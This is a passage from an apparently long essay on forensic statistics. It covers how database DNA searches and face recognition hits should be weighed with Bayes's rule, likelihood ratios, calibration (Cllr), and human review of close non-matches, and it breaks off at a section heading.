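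They stop cancelling if someone combines the prior from one column with the likelihood ratio from the other. A juror who thinks of Puckett as one man among 2 million, and then hears that the evidence multiplies the odds by only 3.25, would conclude that the odds against him are about 615,000 to 1. A juror who starts from the 17% chance that the database contains the source, and multiplies the corresponding odds by 1.32 million, would be 99.9996% sure that Puckett is the source. Donnelly and Friedman worried most about the first mistake. Jurors naturally think about the defendant, not the database, so if an expert gives them the ratio for the database, they will probably apply it to the defendant.

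The "one in three" figure is the average number of false hits from a database of this size that does not contain the source. (The chance of at least one is 26%.) Washington Monthly wrongly calls it the actual chance of a false match in Puckett's case. Reading np as the probability that Puckett was innocent, or that somebody else left the DNA, is a form of the prosecutor's fallacy. With 2 million possible sources, the probability that somebody else left the DNA is 60%, so a juror who took "one in three" as the chance of a mistake would have had too much confidence in the match.

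The answer depends heavily on N, as the next table shows.

| Possible sources (N) | Share of them in the database | Likelihood ratio for Puckett | Probability that he is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 338,000 | 100% | infinite | 100% |
| 500,000 | 68% | 3.4 million | 87% |
| 1 million | 34% | 1.66 million | 62% |
| 2 million | 17% | 1.32 million | 40% |
| 5 million | 7% | 1.18 million | 19% |
| 10 million | 3% | 1.14 million | 10% |
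| 100 million | 0.3% | 1.10 million | 1% |

In the lower rows, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.1 million, the value for a suspect whom the police tested without any search. Clearing other people strengthens the match noticeably only when the database covers a good part of the possible sources. With N at 2 million, the probability that Puckett was the source would have been 35% instead of 40% if the police had picked him at random and tested only him.

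Many people in a modern database could not have committed the 1972 crime because they were women, children at the time, or not yet born. Suppose only 150,000 of the 338,000 were men of a suitable age, and N is still 2 million. The expected number of false hits among possible suspects falls by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.14, but the probability that Puckett was the source drops only from 40% to 37%.

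The assumption that everyone was equally likely makes a bigger difference. The database held sex offenders and violent criminals, who were presumably more likely than other men to have committed this murder. Donnelly and Friedman allow for this with a multiplier, m, which is how many times more likely each person in the database is to have committed it than each person outside. This multiplies the posterior odds by m. If m were 10, the probability for Puckett would be 87%.

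The other evidence was mixed. Three women testified that Puckett had sexually assaulted them in the 1970s, threatening them with a knife or an ice pick. But old photographs showed him without the beard and curly hair that a witness had described, and none of the fingerprints in the apartment were his. The police also had a strong suspect in 1972, a man who had assaulted another woman four blocks away and whose van contained a parking ticket stained with blood of Sylvester's type. He died in 1978, and the judge did not let Puckett's jury hear about him.

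A formula in Slooten and Meester (2017), *Forensic identification*, shows how much a rival like this could matter without assuming equal priors. The posterior odds are the matched suspect's prior probability divided by p times the prior probability that the source is outside the database. If the other evidence gave the earlier suspect, whose DNA nobody had tested, a 50% chance of being the source, and the other 50% were spread evenly over 2 million men, the probability for Puckett would be about 23%. None of these figures is right for the actual case, but they show that the multiplier for the database and the evidence about one rival can each matter more than the effect the two sides were arguing about.

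All of this assumes the 1 in 1.1 million figure is correct. The stain was probably a mixture of Sylvester's DNA and the killer's, and one locus had three possible readings. If the laboratory misread the profile, the match could be much weaker evidence.

### Testing the arguments on harder cases

Critics of the multiplication rule have looked for cases where it gives absurd answers. Balding and Donnelly imagine a database of everyone on earth. Suppose it holds 8 billion people, p is 1 in a billion and the search returns exactly one match. That person must be the source, since everyone else has been ruled out. But np is 8, so a chance match was almost certain, and by the logic of the coin tosses the match would prove nothing.

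The 1996 report conceded that a search of the whole population would settle whose DNA it was, and said the analysis must allow for a database that covers much of the population. Donnelly and Friedman object that it never explained how to do this. Under its recommended calculation, a match keeps getting weaker as the database grows, however large the database becomes.

Stockmarr's ratio passes this test. It equals 1/8, so a single match correctly counts against the hypothesis that the source is in the database, since one would expect about nine matches if he were. But the prior probability that a database of everyone contains the source is 100%, and no likelihood ratio can reduce that. The ratio gives a wrong answer only if someone treats it as the weight of the evidence against the matching person, because matching would then seem to make him less likely to be the source.

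In another of Balding and Donnelly's examples, the police already suspect a man, and his DNA matches. His lawyer demands that they also search every available database. The search finds no other match, and the lawyer argues that the evidence against the man is now hundreds of thousands of times weaker. This can't be right, since the search has only eliminated other people.

Donnelly and Friedman object to limiting the multiplication rule to people whom nobody suspected before the search, because suspicion comes in degrees. The rule would need a cut-off, and a tiny difference in how much the police suspected someone would then change the reported strength of the evidence by a factor of n. A court would also have to find out what the investigators were thinking when they ordered the test.

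The lawyer may still have a good reason to ask for the search. Suppose Puckett's lawyers had asked the police to search another 500,000 of the 2 million possible sources. The search would have a 52% chance of finding nobody, which would raise the probability that Puckett is the source from 40% to 49%. But it would have a 48% chance of finding at least one more match, which would lower the probability to 30% on average. The search could therefore help or hurt the defence, and the rule is absurd because it would make the search help the defence whatever the result.

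The rule also works badly for investigations that don't search a whole database. If the police check one profile at random and it matches, the rule makes no adjustment, because they have made only one comparison. If they then check everyone else and find no other match, the rule makes the evidence weaker, although they have learned only that the others are innocent. Detectives often test one suspect after another until somebody matches. If they are determined to continue for as long as it takes, a match is certain, and by the same logic it would be worthless. Balding and Donnelly point out that this would discredit the DNA evidence in almost every current case.

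A database that cannot contain the culprit is a harder test for the other side. Suppose the police search the profiles of 1,000 people who were all in prison on the night of the crime, p is 1 in a million, and one prisoner matches. The likelihood ratio for him is about a million, and an expert who reported only that number would make an innocent man look guilty. Washington Monthly describes a similar match from 2004, when Chicago detectives compared DNA from a burglary, at six loci, with the Illinois database. The DNA matched a woman who had been in jail at the time of the burglary.

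But her prior probability was zero, and a million times zero is zero. Slooten and Meester's formula gives this answer, and so does Stockmarr's method, because the prior odds that the database contains the source are also zero. The coin-toss reasoning does worst, because np is only 0.001 in the prison example, so a statistician who followed it would reject the idea that the source was outside the database, even though everyone knows that he was. Multiplying by n is therefore not a reliable safeguard against a bad hit, and neither is a likelihood ratio unless the person using it also considers the prior.

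### How the two sides fit together

Much of the dispute arose because the two sides were answering different questions. In 2003, Ronald Meester and Marjan Sjerps made this point in *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* by comparing the dispute with the two-stain problem. Two people each leave a stain at a crime scene, and a suspect matches one of the stains. The likelihood ratio is about 1/p for the hypothesis that he left that stain, but about 1/(2p) for the hypothesis that he left one of the two. The prior odds that he left either stain are twice the prior odds that he left that one, so the posterior odds are the same. Meester and Sjerps therefore advised concentrating on the posterior odds. A database search has the same structure, with n in place of 2.

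Storvik and Egeland used classical statistics, which judges a procedure by how often it leads to errors. If police ran 1,000 searches with the same numbers as Puckett's, about 611 would return nobody, 77 would return two or more people, and 312 would return exactly one. If they accused somebody whenever there was exactly one match, they would accuse the source in 124 searches and an innocent man in 188.

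The procedure therefore produces a false accusation in 19% of all searches. When p is small and the database covers only a little of the population, this rate is close to np. But most of the 1,000 searches lead to no accusation and never reach a court. Of the 312 that produce a defendant, 60% produce the wrong one, as the posterior probability of 40% implies. Storvik and Egeland conclude that classical statistics and Bayes's rule agree once the statistician counts only the cases that could reach a court. They also note that the error rate over all searches is always lower than the rate among single matches. Supporters of the np rule meant it to be cautious, but a court that relied on the overall error rate would underestimate the risk of a mistake.

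Their calculation assumes a prior probability of n/N that the source is in the database, which is the kind of assumption classical statisticians had hoped to avoid. Without some such assumption, neither error rate can be calculated.

Slooten and Meester separate three questions. The first is whether the source is in the database, which is the question Stockmarr's ratio applies to. The second is whether a particular matching person is the source, which a court has to decide. The third is how often single matches from a database are right in the long run, whoever they point to. The likelihood ratio for the third question is also 1/(np), and this question matters to anyone who runs a database or decides whom to add to it.

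Larger databases can do worse on this third question. Suppose p is 1 in a million and a database of 100,000 people has a 30% chance of containing the source of a typical stain. About 81% of its single matches will be correct. If the government adds another 100,000 people who rarely commit crimes, the chance of containing the source might rise only to 35%, and the share of single matches that are correct would fall to 73%. Doubling the database raises that share only if it more than doubles the odds that the database contains the source.

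Critics of large databases are right that adding people who are unlikely to be criminals produces more hits on such people. But it doesn't weaken the evidence against someone who was already in the database and is still the only match. If anything, that evidence becomes stronger, because the new people have also been checked and didn't match.

### What a jury should hear

People who agree on the posterior probability can still disagree about what an expert should say in court, because experts usually leave the prior to the jury. Slooten and Meester point out that this is awkward when the likelihood ratio itself depends on priors. The full likelihood ratio for a database match depends on them because it includes the chance that the source was among the people the search excluded.

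Balding and Donnelly suggest leaving out this adjustment and reporting the ordinary ratio, 1/p, which needs no estimate of N and slightly favours the defendant. Donnelly and Friedman would have the expert state the match probability and, where it matters, add that the laboratory compared the stain with a certain number of other people, none of whom matched. The disadvantage is that jurors may infer from this that the defendant was in a police database, and so probably had a criminal record.

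Some supporters of the NRC's approach were also dissatisfied with multiplying by n. Richard Lempert, a law professor who had served on the 1992 committee, thought the 1996 rule was a step backward and preferred to require a second test. Retesting is sensible when there is enough DNA, and it can expose some laboratory mistakes. But the 1992 rule also discards the first result, which is valid evidence, and it is least workable for old and damaged stains like the one in Puckett's case. Storvik and Egeland report that most scientists in the field prefer the likelihood ratio for the individual.

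That preference is sound only if the jury knows how the police found the defendant. Jurors who don't know will probably assume that the police had another reason to suspect him. If they give him even a 10% chance of being the source before hearing about the DNA, a p of 1 in 1.1 million raises the odds to about 122,000 to 1. If they know that he was one of 2 million possible sources, the same evidence raises the probability to only 35% to 40%. Hiding the search from Puckett's jury therefore distorted the evidence far more than leaving out the "one in three" figure, which the judge called "essentially irrelevant". The usual reason for hiding the search did not apply, because the jury heard about his earlier crimes anyway.

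One way to give jurors the missing information is to show them the posterior probability for a range of priors, as the 1996 chapter recommends for any use of Bayes's rule in court. In a database case, this could be a table like the one above for different values of N. It would make clear that a prior has to be chosen and leave that choice to the jury.

American courts have mostly treated the matter as a question of relevance. In *United States v. Jenkins* (2005), a trial judge in Washington, D.C. had excluded a database match because experts disagreed about which statistic to use. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed. It held that the experts accepted the mathematics behind each statistic and disagreed only about which one was relevant, which was a question for the law rather than science.

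The Supreme Court of California took a similar view in *People v. Nelson* in 2008. A search of about 184,000 profiles had linked Dennis Nelson to the 1976 rape and murder of a college student. The police took a new sample from him, and it matched the semen on her sweater and on a swab from her body. The jury heard that the chance of a random match was at most 1 in 930 sextillion, a number with 24 digits. The court ruled that this evidence was properly admitted, and that using the ordinary statistic after a database search did not require fresh proof that scientists accepted the method.

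In Nelson's case the choice of statistic made no practical difference. Multiplying by 184,000 gives about 1 in 5 quintillion, still hundreds of millions of times smaller than one over the world's population. The defence did not deny that the semen was his, but claimed that he and the victim had had consensual sex before she disappeared. With a profile this complete, a chance match is much less likely than a laboratory error, which Donnelly and Friedman say jurors should consider separately. The choice of statistic matters for partial profiles like the one in Puckett's case, where p is large enough that somebody outside the database could easily match too.

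## Turning a similarity score into a likelihood ratio

A DNA profile usually either matches a stain or doesn't, and population data supply a value for p. Face search software produces a similarity score instead. To use that score in Bayes's rule, an analyst first has to find out how much more often the right person gets it than a wrong person does.

### Three meanings of "93% match"

A "93% match" on a screen may be a similarity score. Most face recognition programs turn each face into a list of numbers and measure how close two lists are. The scale is arbitrary. If a developer squared every score, 0.93 would become 0.86, but the candidates would stay in the same order and the evidence would be equally strong. Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026), in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*, call such a score "not forensically meaningful" on its own.

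The figure could also be a percentile, meaning that the candidate scored higher than 93% of wrong candidates would. A percentile has a fixed meaning, but in a pool of a million, about 70,000 wrong candidates would score at least as high. A rank is even less informative, because some candidate ranks first in every search.

Finally, the figure could be a probability of identity, meaning a 93% chance that the candidate is the source. A detective needs this probability to know how much to believe the hit. Software that has only compared two images can't calculate it, because the probability also depends on the prior. But with enough test data, a developer or a forensic laboratory can convert the score into a likelihood ratio, which the detective can then combine with a prior to get the probability of identity.

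### Dividing one curve by the other

The analyst starts with two collections of image pairs, one in which each pair shows the same person and one in which each pair shows two different people. The pairs should resemble the case, so if the trace is a blurry still and the record is a police portrait, each pair should also consist of a blurry still and a portrait. The software scores every pair, and the analyst draws a curve for each collection showing how common each score is. The score-based likelihood ratio is the height of the same-person curve divided by the height of the different-person curve, both at the score observed in the case.

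In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017) calculated likelihood ratios for similarity scores using simulated fingerprints. They made two impressions of each of 10,000 artificial fingers and degraded one impression of each finger to look like a print from a crime scene. A standard program then scored 10,000 pairs from the same finger and 100,000 pairs from different fingers. A score of 6 was about ten times as common among pairs from different fingers as among pairs from the same finger, so its likelihood ratio was about 0.1. A score of 13 was equally common in both groups, so it was not evidence either way. A score of 20 had a likelihood ratio of about 10.

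The right pairs scored as high as 227, but no wrong pair scored above 36. To compute the ratio at a score of 37, the analyst would have to divide by zero. Analysts usually solve this by fitting a smooth curve to the wrong pairs' scores and extending it beyond the data, but then the ratio depends on the choice of curve. Lund and Iyer found that the curves compatible with their data put no upper limit on the ratio at 37 or 38.

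Hits from very large searches tend to fall in this region. If wrong candidates in the pool score like random wrong pairs, the top score among a million of them has about a 91% chance of beating all the scores from 100,000 wrong test pairs.

Some tools compare the areas under the ends of the curves instead of their heights. *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (Neumann, 2019) examines one of them, FRStat, a fingerprint program from a US military laboratory. FRStat divides the probability that a same-finger pair would score lower than the observed score by the probability that a different-finger pair would score higher. Its developers said the result was not a likelihood ratio, but the laboratory's standard report wording described it as one. In Neumann's simulations, numbers calculated this way generally overstated the strength of the evidence, most dangerously when the prints came from different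 people.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A system is well calibrated if its likelihood ratios are the right size, so that a ratio of 100, for example, is 100 times as common among right pairs as among wrong ones. Software can rank candidates perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance by reporting a ratio of a million whenever the correct one is a thousand.

The usual measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which researchers first proposed for speaker recognition in 2006. To calculate it, they run the system on pairs whose true status they know, and give each reported ratio (LR) a penalty:

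Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over right pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over wrong pairs]

| Reported ratio | Penalty if the pair is right | Penalty if the pair is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 6.66 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 6.66 |
| 1 million | almost 0 | 19.9 |

A perfect system has a Cllr of 0, while one that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, and so provides no information, has a Cllr of 1. Users would do better to ignore a system with a Cllr above 1.

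van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, explain how to split the cost into two parts. An algorithm keeps the ratios in the same order but replaces them with the best-calibrated values that this order allows. The cost that remains comes from failing to separate right pairs from wrong ones, and the cost that disappears came from poor calibration. In *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026), a neural network that compares glass fragments had a Cllr of 0.0225 in a typical run, of which 0.007 was due to calibration. In the worst of 21 runs, its calibration was good for middling ratios but off for very small and very large ones.

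A low Cllr can hide errors of this kind, which matter most in a massive search. If a program reports a ratio of a million for 1 in 10,000 wrong pairs, its Cllr rises by only 0.001, but a search of a million people would return about 100 innocent people with that ratio. In a well-calibrated system, at most one wrong pair in a million can have a ratio of a million or more, because such ratios must be at least a million times as common among right pairs and can't occur in more than 100% of those. Anyone who plans to search a large pool should therefore check both the Cllr and how often wrong pairs get extreme ratios.

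A good Cllr value is also hard to define. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated systems, and 80 of the publications reported a Cllr. The values for face comparison ranged from 0.12 to 1.662, but researchers had used such different test images that the values are little help in judging which system is better. None of the DNA publications reported a Cllr.

### The posterior for each candidate in a pool

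Once every candidate has a likelihood ratio, one formula gives the probability that each of them is the source. Slooten and Meester derived it for familial DNA searches, which look for relatives of the person who left a stain. Relatives share only part of a profile, so these searches produce a range of ratios, as face searches do. If π_i is candidate i's prior, r_i is that candidate's likelihood ratio and π_0 is the prior probability that the source is outside the pool, the posterior is

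π_i r_i / (π_0 + Σ π_j r_j)

where the sum covers everyone in the pool. Each candidate's weight is the prior multiplied by the ratio. People outside the pool keep their prior weight, because the search has compared none of them with the trace. A candidate's posterior is their share of the total weight.

Suppose a pool of 1,000,000 people has a 50% chance of containing the source, and everyone in it is equally likely to be the source. Each person's prior is then 1 in 2 million. The top candidate has a likelihood ratio of 200,000, the runner-up has 50,000, and the ratios of the other 999,998 people add up to 400,000.

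| Possible source | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top candidate | 1 in 2 million | 200,000 | 0.1 | 12% |
| Runner-up | 1 in 2 million | 50,000 | 0.025 | 3% |
| Everyone else in the pool | almost 50% | 0.4 on average | 0.2 | 24% |
| Someone outside the pool | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 61% |

The search has made the top candidate about 240,000 times more likely to be the source than before, and four times as likely as anyone else in the pool, but the candidate is still probably the wrong person. A detective who started from even odds instead of the prior would be 99.9995% sure that the candidate was the source.

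The search has also lowered the probability that the pool contains the source, from 50% to 39%. Slooten and Meester show that, with equal priors, a search raises this probability only if the average likelihood ratio of everyone in the pool is above 1. Here the average is 0.65, despite the top candidate's high ratio.

The other candidates' low scores strengthen the case against the top one. If the software had compared the trace with that person alone, the probability would be 9% instead of 12%. Excluding other people in a DNA search slightly strengthens a match in the same way. The formula for a single DNA match is a special case of this one, with a ratio of 1/p for the person who matches and 0 for everyone else.

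The assumption about π_0 makes a bigger difference. The top candidate's probability would be 31% if the source were certain to be in the pool, but 2% if there were a 90% chance that the source was outside it.

An investigator choosing whom to look at should rank candidates by weight, not by similarity score. A runner-up who lives near the crime scene may deserve attention before a top candidate who lives abroad. Slooten and Meester suggest working down the list until the chosen candidates account for a set share of the total weight inside the pool. In the example, the top two account for only 38% of it, so a detective who examined just those two would probably miss the source even if the source was in the pool.

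They also describe a method that needs no priors. The investigator sets a threshold on the ratio that a true relative would exceed with, say, 90% probability, and follows up everyone above it. This controls the chance of missing the relative, but it doesn't give the probability that any particular candidate is the relative.

### Comparing the top score with the best wrong score

An analyst can also allow for the size of the pool by asking how often a search would produce a top score this high if the source were not in the pool. The reference data then come from whole searches of pools of the same size, some with the source and some without, rather than from random wrong pairs.

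In a pool of a million wrong candidates, any one of them could be the one who comes first. A given top score is therefore a million times easier to get from a search without the source than from one particular wrong candidate. This reduces the top candidate's ratio from 200,000 to 0.2. (In either kind of search, everyone else must also score lower, but that requirement affects both sides equally and cancels.)

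As with the two likelihood ratios for a DNA match, the smaller ratio must be multiplied by a different prior, the odds that the pool contains the source. Those odds were even before the search, and multiplying them by 0.2 gives odds of 1 to 5 that the top candidate is the source rather than someone outside the pool. The whole-pool formula gives the same odds, with a 12% chance that the top candidate is the source and a 61% chance that the source is outside the pool. The remaining 27% is the chance that the source is in the pool but did not rank first.

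An analyst can account for the million candidates in the prior or in the ratio, but doing both counts the pool twice. Multiplying the ratio of 0.2 by the prior of 1 in 2 million would put the top candidate's probability at 1 in 10 million instead of about 1 in 8.

A US committee on DNA methods gave advice on familial searches that can lead to this mistake. It recommended dividing a candidate's likelihood ratio by the number of people in the database and pursuing the lead only if the result was large enough. Slooten and Meester point out that the result is not the likelihood ratio for that candidate being the relative, though it can still be a sensible way to choose leads. If the database has a 50% chance of containing a relative, the result equals the odds that the relative is this candidate rather than someone outside the database. But a later reader may treat it as the weight of the evidence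 and apply a tiny prior as well.

### How large the ratios for faces are

*Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* (Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues, 2024) tested three face recognition programs on 17 comparisons between police portraits and security video. The comparisons came from a 2015 test for forensic examiners, whose own ratios had a Cllr of about 0.45. ArcFace's best Cllr was close to 1, so its ratios were nearly useless on this material. Facenet reached 0.8. QMagFace, which takes image quality into account, reached 0.26 with one way of combining video frames and 0.13 with another. Luck may explain part of the 0.13 result, because there were only 17 comparisons and many variants to choose from.

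Calibrating the scores on reference pairs with similar attributes, such as pose and facial expression, gave better results than using random pairs. Sharpening the faces with an AI program made the results worse, although the sharpened images scored higher on a quality measure. Such programs add plausible detail that may not belong to the real face.

In one analysis, the average likelihood ratio for pairs that showed the same person was 1.7 when the researchers used all the image pairs, and about 10 when they kept only the best tenth. A ratio of 10 helps if there are two suspects, but it only raises a probability of 1 in 2 million to 1 in 200,000.

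Human examiners' opinions can also serve as scores. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026) reanalyzes tests in which professional face examiners rated pairs of photographs, using ratings such as "strong support for same person". The researchers used the spread of ratings to place each pair on a scale of support, then divided the curve for all same-person pairs by the curve for all different-person pairs, as one would with software scores.

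The highest ratio for any pair was about 27 in a study by NIST, 50 in two European tests, 264 in three tests by an American company and 506 in a 2024 test by another. The examiners' wording implied much higher ratios. In the NIST study, 30 of 57 examiners chose "strong support" for the pair with a ratio of 27, a phrase British guidelines use for ratios of 1,000 to 10,000. For a typical same-person pair in the European tests, about three quarters of examiners chose wording that implied a higher ratio than the one calculated.

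Even a ratio of 506 would raise a prior of one in a million to only 0.05%.

These figures may not apply to easier cases, since some of the tests used deliberately difficult images, such as masked faces or photographs taken many years apart. They also describe examiners as a group, not any one examiner. The NIST study had only eight pairs that showed different people, too few to demonstrate a ratio in the thousands directly. Aggadi and colleagues checked the fitted curve against the actual answers and found that, if anything, it understated how often pairs of different people received high ratings, which would make the calculated ratios too large.

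For clear photographs, NIST's tests of the best search software on police portraits imply a likelihood ratio of roughly 12 billion for a hit above a strict threshold, leaving aside relatives and filing errors. "Face recognition" evidence can therefore range from barely separating two suspects to identifying one person in a country. A likelihood ratio shows that difference, as long as the reference images resemble those in the case.

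### Unsuitable reference data and lost information

Suitable reference data are often scarce. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), a paper on deciding whether one person wrote two texts, points out that the analyst needs realistic examples to calibrate the ratios and then more of them to test the calibration.

The choice of wrong pairs is particularly important. FRStat's developers paired fingerprints at random with other people's. In the comparisons with 15 marked features, 5 of 2,000 wrong pairs scored above zero, while the fitted curve predicted only one or two. In two further tests of 100 wrong pairs each, 6 scored above zero in one and 24 in the other. As Neumann reads the documentation, these tests used close non-matches from a database of about 100 million prints. He argues that the developers should have built the tool on close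 non-matches from the start, because examiners use it only when two prints already look alike.

The right reference data for a likelihood ratio depend on the prior. Suppose a search of 100 million prints has produced a suspect, and a juror starts by thinking he is as likely as not to be the source. A ratio based on random pairs of prints would then greatly exaggerate the case against him. If the juror instead starts from a prior of 1 in 100 million, random pairs are the right comparison, and using close non-matches would count the size of the pool twice. People rarely start from a prior that small, so reference data from real searches are probably safer for most users.

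Another objection is that a single score discards information. It measures how similar two items are, but not how rare their shared features are. Neumann illustrates this with blood groups. Two random Americans have the same group 38% of the time, so a ratio based only on "same group" is always 2.6. If the examiner considers which group they share, a match on the common group O has a ratio of 2.3, while one on the rare group AB has a ratio of 25. The score-based ratio therefore slightly overstates the evidence against suspects with common groups and greatly understates it for those with rare ones. Similarly, a high face score is weaker evidence if the person in the still has a very ordinary face.

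A massive search partly solves this problem. It compares this trace with a million people, nearly all of whom aren't its source, so their scores show how often strangers resemble this face. If the face is ordinary, many of them will score high and the top candidate's ratio will fall. The search can't show how other photographs of the source would score, so the same-person curve must still come from other data.

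Analysts can also model the original measurements instead of scores, as *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* does for glass. This keeps the information about rarity, but it requires a model of how all the measurements vary together, which is much harder to build for faces than for glass.

### Whether an expert should hand over a ratio

Lund and Iyer, statisticians at NIST, object to giving someone else a likelihood ratio to use. Bayes's rule describes how one person should combine their own prior with their own ratio. It doesn't support multiplying a juror's prior by an expert's ratio, which reflects choices about data and models that the juror might not have made.

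Lund and Iyer show how much modelling choices can matter, using glass fragments from a suspect's clothing and a broken window. Three versions of a textbook model, which differed only in how much they smoothed the data, gave likelihood ratios of 196, 184 and 72. Other curves that fitted the same data produced a wider range. Lund and Iyer therefore want experts to report the ratios under several sets of assumptions, from strict to loose, so that others can see how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

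People with the same data can reasonably disagree. In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (Lund and Iyer, 2022), a machine tosses a coin eight times and gets five heads followed by three tails. One observer assumes that the machine is fair and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%. Another is unsure about the machine and says 60%. A third suspects that each toss depends on the one before it and says 32.5%. All three have applied Bayes's rule correctly. Meester and Slooten, in *Probability and Forensic Evidence*, also accept that two people may assess the same information differently, but they see Bayes's rule as the right tool for legal evidence.

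In their 2022 paper, Lund and Iyer also answer their critics. Gittelson and colleagues had agreed that jurors must form their own ratio, but said that nobody had claimed otherwise. Lund and Iyer reply by quoting textbooks and articles that tell recipients to multiply their odds by the expert's number. Aitken and Nordgaard defended this practice as "an excellent method" of passing information from an expert to a decision maker. In another reply, Aitken and colleagues argued that the likelihood ratio is the only reasonable measure of the strength of evidence. Lund and Iyer respond that this argument shows why people need a ratio for their own reasoning, but not why they should adopt someone else's.

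The difference is smaller in practice than in theory. Lund and Iyer accept that jurors, who can't build their own statistical models, have to rely on experts to some extent. They want the expert to supply test results, such as how often the same method went wrong in blind trials, so that the recipient can judge how much to rely on the opinion. They also concede that experts may agree closely enough on a good DNA sample from one or two people for others to use the reported ratio as it stands.

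This approach is easy to apply to a search program that reports a ratio of 200,000. The recipient can treat that number as evidence and ask how often the program reports one that high for right pairs and for wrong pairs. Suppose its developers tested 10,000 random wrong pairs and none got such a ratio. With 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, so the test alone supports a ratio of at most about 3,300, even if every right pair scored that high. The rest of the 200,000 comes from extending a curve beyond the data. In the pool of a million, a ratio of 3,300 would give the top candidate a probability of about 0.2% instead of 12%.

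## What human checks and later evidence add to a hit

In the search of a million people, the top candidate had a 12% chance of being the source, even though the software had given them a likelihood ratio of 200,000. Most organizations would have someone review such a hit before acting on it. Suppose a reviewer compares the two photographs and decides that they show the same person. In tests, this reviewer accepts 90% of pairs that show the same person and 1% of pairs that show two people picked at random. The reviewer's "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 90, which seems to raise the probability from 12% to 93%.

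But the software chose the top candidate out of a million people because of the resemblance, so a wrong candidate is a close non-match. If the same reviewer accepts 30% of close non-matches, the likelihood ratio is only 3, and a "yes" raises the probability that the match is correct to 29%.

In general, for a hit that somebody checks afterwards:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the score × likelihood ratio of the check, given the score

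The last term compares right candidates with wrong candidates who scored equally high. Those wrong candidates also tend to look like the source, so any check that relies on appearance loses much of its value, whether a reviewer, a detective or a witness makes it. Evidence unrelated to appearance, such as phone location, keeps its full value because looking like the source doesn't make an innocent person's phone any more likely to have been near the crime.

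### How often reviewers accept a lookalike

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a task Australian passport officers do to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. For each applicant, software searched more than a million passport photographs and listed the eight most similar faces. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or decide that the applicant was not on the list.

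With 18 seconds for each list of faces, 48 untrained people and 24 passport officers both gave the right answer 48% of the time, although the officers made about 60 such checks a day at work. Always answering "not there" would have scored 50%. Seven specialist examiners scored 69%, mainly because they picked wrong faces less often. Years of service made no difference in either group of staff, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. With so few specialists, the study can't show whether training or natural ability made them better.

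Real passport checks are harder in one respect, because the applicant is rarely on the list. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. If a reviewer caught every fraudulent application and wrongly picked someone from a tenth of the other lists, about 2% of the reviewer's picks would be right.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the 30% assumption. The researchers showed 801 untrained people wrong pairs that four commercial face recognition programs had scored highly, without revealing what the software had concluded. Each person judged nine wrong pairs and three right ones, all in clear, front-facing photographs. Participants accepted 67% of the right pairs. They accepted 8.5% of wrong pairs with scores that only 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 wrong pairs reach, and 21% of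 those with scores that only 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million reach. The table shows how these rates would affect the 12% candidate.

| Reviewer and type of wrong pair | Accepts right pairs | Accepts wrong pairs | Likelihood ratio | 12% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined reviewer, random pairs | 90% | 1% | 90 | 93% |
| Imagined reviewer, close non-matches | 90% | 30% | 3 | 29% |
| Edakoth and colleagues, less similar pairs | 67% | 8.5% | 7.9 | 52% |
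| Edakoth and colleagues, most similar pairs | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 31% |

A rejection by these reviewers is also fairly weak evidence. They rejected a third of the right pairs, so a rejection would lower the 12% to about 5%.

The right pairs in this experiment were the lowest-scoring ones that the software still accepted, so reviewers would probably recognize typical right pairs more often. But the wrong pairs came from photographs of only about 2,100 people. The best wrong candidate from a pool of a million would usually be at least as similar as the hardest pairs in the test, and a crime photograph would be of worse quality. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to make more mistakes in those conditions.

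Reviewers' errors also depended on the software. For the most similar wrong pairs, the published sensitivity figures imply that reviewers accepted about 17% from two of the programs and 29% from another. The four programs had comparable accuracy on their own, so a buyer who compared only their error rates would miss this difference. Argueta and colleagues cite earlier work by Clothier and others in which newer, more accurate software also made the reviewer's job harder, because the wrong faces on its lists were more confusing.

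A strict threshold leaves far fewer mistakes in total, though each one that remains is harder for a person to catch. Among 10 million wrong comparisons, about 9,000 would score in the lower range that Edakoth and colleagues tested. Reviewers who accepted 8.5% of those would let through 765. Only 90 would score in the highest range, and reviewers who accepted 21% of those would let through 19. The difficulty of catching high-scoring mistakes is therefore not a reason to prefer worse software or a lower threshold.

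Fingerprint examiners are much better at their task, but they also struggle with close non-matches. Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies*, reanalyzed a 2011 experiment in which 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints. When the print was clear enough to identify someone, examiners declared a match for 61% of pairs from the same finger and 6 of 4,083 pairs from different fingers, a likelihood ratio of about 420. The reanalysis produced similar estimates but with much more uncertainty, because the same examiners and prints appeared repeatedly in the data.

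Koehler and Liu (2021) looked at a proficiency test with two close non-matches. About 16% of answers on one and 28% on the other were false identifications. If examiners still identified 61% of right pairs, an identification in such a case would have a likelihood ratio of only 2 to 4. These rates come from only two pairs of prints. The 2011 experiment also used wrong pairs that a database search had found, so the error rate must depend heavily on how close the non-match is.

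### When reviewers know what the software found

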